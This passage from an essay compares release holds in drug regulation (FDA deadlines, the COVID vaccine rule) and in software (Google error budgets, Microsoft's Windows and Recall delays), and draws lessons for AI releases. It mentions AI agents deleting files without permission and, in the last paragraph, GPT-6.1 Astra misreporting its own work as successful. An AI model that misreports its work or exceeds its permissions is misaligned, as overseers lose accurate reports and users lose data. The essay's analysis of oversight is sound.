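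Beta blockers, which slow the heart, provide evidence both for and against delaying approval. When the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol for heart-attack survivors in 1981, officials expected it to save thousands of lives a year, so critics could reasonably ask how many people had died waiting. But practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors prescribed and the FDA had not approved, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

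The people who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than those injured by an unsafe one. The family of a child with thalidomide deformities can testify before Congress. A man who dies of a heart attack while the FDA reviews a drug that might have saved him looks like any other heart patient, and his family may never learn that the drug existed. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving an unsafe drug than holding back a safe one.

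In the earlier hypothetical example, the release threshold was 9.1 per cent when everyone's losses counted, and 25 per cent for a company that bore only 30 per cent of the harm. If a regulator gets the full blame for unsafe releases but feels only a tenth of the loss from blocking a safe product, its threshold falls to 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1 per cent. Moving the decision from a company to a regulator can therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

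This bias is not permanent. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's offices, which made the victims of delay visible. Congress later used deadlines to try to speed up approvals, since a missed deadline is also easy to see.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency agrees to deadlines for its reviews. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance, and 12 months, later reduced to ten, for others. The FDA had to meet the target for 90 per cent of applications or risk losing the fees. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent each year on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

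Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in a 2008 study whether these deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted later safety problems, including withdrawals from the market for safety reasons and new "black-box" warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers from Carpenter's team, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed others. The team published corrected figures that July. A partly different group of researchers returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), using more recent data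 and controlling for the disease treated, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience.

| Analysis | Later problem | Odds ratio, near-deadline drugs against others |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Withdrawal or black-box warning | 5.3 |
| July 2008, corrected | Withdrawal or black-box warning | 3.4 |
| 2012 | New black-box warning | 3.3 |
| 2012 | Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 |
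| 2012 | Company stopped selling a form of the drug | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The two figures for 2008 can be calculated from the published percentages. In the corrected data, about 13 of 88 near-deadline drugs (15 per cent) had a serious problem, compared with about 11 of 226 others (5 per cent). Because so few drugs had problems, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.

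The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals is stronger. For priority drugs under the new law, Carpenter and colleagues found that a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell to about a twelfth of that peak by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992.

It is harder to show that the rush caused the safety problems. Reviewers may finish straightforward drugs early and leave difficult ones until the deadline, in which case the drugs approved late would have had more safety problems anyway. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 analysis had left out obvious confounding variables (other differences that might explain the result) and contained clear errors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant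 link between the deadline and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending its own work.

The two sides may also have meant different things by "near the deadline". An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, but only 28 per cent of the drugs in the corrected 2008 data did. The figures may differ because a company that resubmits a drug gets a new deadline, which a researcher counting from the first submission would miss.

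Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, provide some independent support. They found that regulators also hurry to finish pending work before informal deadlines such as the end of the year. About 20 per cent of approvals come in December, more than twice what an even spread across the months would give, and drugs approved then have more adverse outcomes. Together, the studies make it likely that deadlines affect when officials decide. It is plausible but unproven that deadlines also make their decisions worse.

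Even if deadlines do some harm, they may still help patients overall by getting good drugs to them sooner. The FDA can also meet a deadline by sending an application back, so it doesn't have to approve a doubtful drug.

### The two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines

The FDA faced a more public deadline in 2020, when President Trump often said that the country might have a COVID-19 vaccine before the election on 3 November (Medical Xpress, *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine*, 2020). The quickest way to provide one was an emergency use authorisation, which lets people use an unapproved product on less evidence than full approval requires.

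On 6 October the FDA set out the evidence it wanted before authorising a COVID-19 vaccine. Final-stage trials should have a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants had been observed for that long. The agency also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to PharmTech (2020), and at least five severe cases of COVID-19 among volunteers given a placebo (a dummy injection), according to GBH (2020). If a vaccine had no effect and the trial's two groups were the same size, the chance of five severe cases all occurring in the placebo group would be about 3 per cent.

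Serious reactions to vaccines usually begin within about six weeks, so the required two months of follow-up would reveal most of those common enough to appear in a trial. The number of volunteers limited how rare a reaction the trial could detect. If none of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, it probably affects fewer than one in 1,000, but it could still harm thousands once millions have had the vaccine.

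The two-month condition made authorisation before the election very unlikely. News organisations reported that the White House had blocked the guidance, though two unnamed officials denied this to GBH. The FDA included some of the guidance in briefing documents for a meeting of its outside advisers and issued the full version hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Once the standard was public, anyone could see whether a vaccine met it, and officials who wanted to lower it would have had to explain why.

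The FDA had no legal duty to follow its own standard, because its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) consists of nonbinding recommendations, which it issued without first asking for public comment. But vaccine makers supported clear standards because they needed people to trust the product. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's vaccine scientists, also tied public confidence to the rigour of the criteria, including the length of follow-up.

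Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, applied for authorisation on 20 November once it had the two months of safety data the FDA required, and received it on 11 December. Waiting for the data took at most 11 of the 32 days between the first result and the authorisation. Even a short wait mattered when more than a thousand Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day, though the first doses were scarce and took weeks to give protection. Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, so the FDA's review probably added more delay than the two-month rule.

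The rule could not catch very rare harm. In April 2021, US health agencies paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of about 6.8 million people vaccinated with it, developed an unusual kind of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later with a new warning. A longer trial of the same size probably would not have settled whether the vaccine caused such clots. Officials needed to monitor the vaccine after its release and have the power to stop its use.

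The two-month rule was a clear exit criterion that the FDA set before it knew the trial results, unlike OpenAI's loose condition for resuming training in September 2026. The FDA could also revise its standard openly. Its *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) was the third version in under eight months.

### What AI companies lack

The FDA's objection to thalidomide had legal force, so Merrell could not overrule Kelsey the way OpenAI overruled its testers on the GPT-4o update. No outside authority in the United States has that power over a new AI model, although several proposals discussed earlier would create one. Kelsey depended on the company for information, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The 1962 law addressed this by requiring reports starting with the first human tests. An AI regulator that saw a model only just before release would know little about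 what the model had done during training or internal use.

Medical regulators and companies also agree on endpoints, the outcomes they will use to judge a trial. The main COVID-19 vaccine trials counted laboratory-confirmed cases of illness, and the FDA had said in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent at least half of them. AI companies have no comparable, agreed way to measure whether an agent stays within its instructions.

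In a controlled trial, patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or to get a placebo or an existing treatment, so a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. AI companies could use their A/B tests to compare how often two versions of a model delete files without permission, instead of which version users prefer. But such a test would reveal much less about misuse. A drug's side effects mostly appear in the people who take it, whereas the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the model may be in either group or may never have used the model.

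Controlled trials also take time, and the product has to stay the same until they end. A drug's molecule does not change during a three-year study, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with another version within seven weeks, which is shorter than the follow-up period the FDA wanted for a vaccine.

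## Release holds in ordinary software

Software companies usually give a new version to a small share of their users first, which engineers call a canary release. They watch how it performs and restore the old version if it causes trouble. They accept that some faults will reach users and try to limit the damage. They have to decide how much trouble justifies restoring the old version, which is easier to do before a particular release is at stake.

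### Google's error budget

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on running large services, describes how the company turns that decision into a number. Product managers set a reliability target for a service, and the error budget is the amount of failure that target allows. A service that must be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for the other 0.1 per cent, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Part of a large service can fail while the rest works, so Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives the example of a service that handles a million requests in four weeks. With a 99.9 per cent target, its budget is 1,000 errors.

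The team can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget is left. Once errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget, Thurgood's policy stops all changes except top-priority repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

Canary releases make the budget last longer. Suppose a new version makes one request in ten fail. If every user has that version, the failures will use up a 30-day budget in about seven hours. If only 1 per cent of users have it, the budget will last the full 30 days, which gives engineers plenty of time to notice the fault and go back to the old version.

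Google judges its product developers largely on how quickly they deliver new features, and its reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. The two groups therefore tend to disagree about risky releases, and without a rule the result may depend on who negotiates better. With an error budget, they argue about the reliability target before either side knows which release it will stop, and a monitoring system then measures how the service performs against it. Developers who see the budget running low have their own reason to test more, because another outage would delay their launch.

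The budget also determines who bears the burden of proof. While some of it remains, anyone who wants to stop a release has to make the case for stopping it, but once it runs out, the next release can be held without proof that it is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers had no such limit to cite the night before the Challenger launch.

Security fixes are exempt because holding them back would leave users exposed to a known danger. Under Thurgood's policy, an outage the team did not cause, such as a company-wide network failure, can still use up the budget and stop releases, but the developers may keep building new features in the meantime. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

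Teams can relax the rule under pressure. Google Cloud (2018) points out that one major outage could use up a month's error budget in a day, and that freezing releases for a month "may not be acceptable" in practice. It recommends at least slowing releases sharply. A team that keeps running out of budget can also ask for a lower reliability target. Google considers this legitimate because users often can't tell very high reliability from slightly lower reliability, but a team could also do it to avoid the rule. Google also acknowledges that error budgets work only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

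Simply counting errors also gives every failure the same weight. In Google's example, engineers can keep an address book running while they fix an occasional failure to load profile pictures, but Google considers it appropriate to take the address book offline entirely if it shows a user's private contacts to somebody else.

### The Windows security review of 2002

Microsoft stopped work on Windows in February 2002 without a budget of this kind. The worms Code Red and Nimda had spread through flaws in its software the year before, and in January its chairman, Bill Gates, had told employees to put security ahead of new features. The analyst Cherry (2002) wrote in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that the Windows division planned to suspend development of its next server system for one month.

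Steve Lipner, who worked on security at Microsoft, described the review in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, a handful of people trained the 8,500 employees who contributed to Windows. Everyone then worked only on security, beginning with threat models, which set out what an attacker might want and how they might get it. Each file in Windows needed a developer's sign-off, which was tracked in a database.

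That exit criterion was clear, but it did not help Microsoft predict how long the work would take. The company had allowed 30 days. That July, Gates (2002) told customers in *Trustworthy Computing* that the review had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. That is about $12,000 for each engineer. Six months later, in *Gates Memo*, he put the length at ten weeks, perhaps because he was counting the training too. Microsoft delayed the server system in March, according to eWeek, and released it in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003.

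Gates later claimed that the work had paid off. In the first 320 days after release, Microsoft issued nine bulletins about serious security flaws in Windows Server 2003, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (2004). The comparison is encouraging, but it cannot isolate the effect of the two-month halt, because Microsoft had also added a final security review before release and changed the system's default settings as a result. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw that all this work had missed.

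After Blaster, Microsoft made the checks a permanent part of development. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains that the 2002 review had squeezed work that belonged at several earlier stages into a few weeks. Under the new process, a security adviser joined each project at the start, and a team independent of the developers reviewed the product two to six months before completion. If this review found a pattern of flaws, the developers had to return to the stage that should have prevented them, not just repair the ones found. An AI company that trains a model on the tasks it failed and then retests it is repairing only the flaws that were found, which this rule was meant to prevent.

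The reviewers also needed their superiors' support. Mike Nash, Microsoft's vice-president for security, recalled in Slashdot's *MS Security VP Mike Nash Replies* that around 2002 product teams often told him they could not go through a security review because of competitors or a date promised to partners. By 2006 few teams asked for exceptions, and his superiors backed him when he refused. Nash was describing his own success, but AI companies face very similar pressures to the ones he remembered.

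### The Windows update that deleted files

By 2018 Microsoft was releasing Windows updates in stages. On 2 October it offered a new version of Windows 10 only to people who checked for updates in the settings. Some of them found their files had disappeared. Microsoft stopped the rollout after two days and withdrew every copy it had distributed through other channels, including copies of the related server system.

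The fault was in code that Microsoft had written to remove empty duplicate folders. Windows lets users move standard folders such as Documents to another drive, and some people who had done this complained of the duplicates after the previous update. In some cases the old folder still had files in it, and the new update deleted those too, as Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explained.

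Microsoft said that users had reported data loss in 0.01 per cent of installations, or one in 10,000. A fault that rare is hard to find by testing, because a group of 1,000 testers would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including anyone affected. But some of Microsoft's very large group of volunteer testers, called Windows Insiders, had reported deleted files in June and August, according to The Register's *Microsoft deletes deleterious file deletion bug from Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018).

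Accounts differ on why the reports did not stop the release. Fortune (2018) relayed a report that nobody had flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few users. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft* cites unnamed sources who said that engineers had read the reports and mistaken them for a familiar, harmless fault. For two years Microsoft had received a few complaints a month from people whose files seemed to be missing after an update because their computers had signed them into a temporary account. The files were safe in their usual account.

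Microsoft responded by letting testers rate the severity of a problem, so that a serious fault would stand out even if few people reported it. This works well if the reports were lost among thousands of others. It helps less if engineers believed they already knew the cause, because testers with the harmless fault, who also thought they had lost all their files, would have rated it as severe too. To tell the two faults apart, someone had to ask a tester to look for the files.

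TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft takes second swing at Windows 10 1809, re-issues troubled upgrade* (2018) reported that the hold lasted 38 days, the longest of its kind for Windows 10. Microsoft gave the repaired version to Insiders on 9 October. It resumed the public release on 13 November, after finding no further data loss among the Insiders or the millions of computers already running the update. Microsoft again started with people who sought out the update, according to its *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018). The staged release had limited how many people lost files, but reinstalling the old version would not have restored those files, and Microsoft could not promise to recover them.

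### The postponements of Recall

Microsoft's Recall regularly saves images of a computer's screen so that the user can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to offer a preview on its new Copilot+ PCs from 18 June. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

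Microsoft had not given Recall to its Windows Insider testers before announcing it. Outside researchers got an early version working on other machines and found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Malicious software running in the user's account could copy months of messages, web pages and documents from that database. One researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that automated this.

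| Period | What Microsoft changed | Release plan at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May to 13 June 2024 | Turned Recall off by default, encrypted the database, and required users to confirm their identity with Windows Hello, its sign-in system | Insiders first, within weeks |
| 13 June to 31 October 2024 | Moved the processing of the images into a protected area of memory, added a filter for passwords and card numbers, made Recall removable, and hired an outside firm to test it | Insiders in December, after an earlier plan for October |
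| 31 October to 22 November 2024 | Said only that it was refining the feature | First Insiders received it on 22 November |
| 22 November 2024 to 25 April 2025 | Extended testing to more types of computer and corrected faults | General release, in stages, from 25 April |

Recall therefore reached the public about ten months late. Microsoft improved the software during the delay, particularly in the first two periods, when it fixed the faults that researchers had demonstrated. But it announced dates without saying what conditions Recall had to meet before release, so outsiders could not tell what work remained when it postponed the test version from October to December.

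Criticism of Recall continued after the delay. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware found that the filter missed some card and social security numbers. In April 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that someone who knew the user's PIN could still open Recall without a fingerprint or face scan. Recall also saves messages from people who never agreed to it, including messages set to disappear. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its window on Windows by default, using a setting designed to protect films from copying. Its developers complained that Microsoft had given them no better way to exclude the app from Recall.

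### What AI companies can borrow

AI companies can use staged access for models on their own servers, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. They can also go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. An error budget would add a trigger that managers could not reinterpret after seeing the results.

Suppose a company tolerates one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 tasks, and its customers give a model 100,000 tasks a day. The budget is 30 deletions in 30 days. If the first stage covers 1 per cent of the tasks, a model that is ten times worse than the limit will delete something without permission about once every ten days. The company would need about 30 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such deletion. A stage of that length could take up a large part of a model's time on the market. A larger stage would produce evidence sooner but expose more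 people.

The exemption for security fixes would also be harder to apply to AI models. A Windows security fix usually changes a small part of the system, whereas a new model may follow its users' instructions better and also be more capable of cyberattacks. A company could describe almost any new model as a safety improvement and release it during a freeze.

If a company has published a model's weights, an exhausted error budget can stop only the next release, which is one more reason to wait before publishing them. Even if the model stays on the company's servers, an error budget is a poor guide to rare, severe harm. A model with a one in 1,000 chance each month of contributing to a catastrophe would have about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten months without one. Until a catastrophe happened, its error budget would look the same as that of a model with no such risk.

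Google can treat its monitoring system as neutral because a failed request usually produces an error that the system can count. But when an agent misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, the answer looks like a success, and a budget based on completed tasks would count it as one. Overall figures can hide serious faults even in ordinary software. When Microsoft released the repaired Windows update, its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) said that Microsoft's quality measurements had been improving with each version. An AI developer would also have to check a sample of apparently successful tasks against independent records of what the model did, and count any false reports against the budget.
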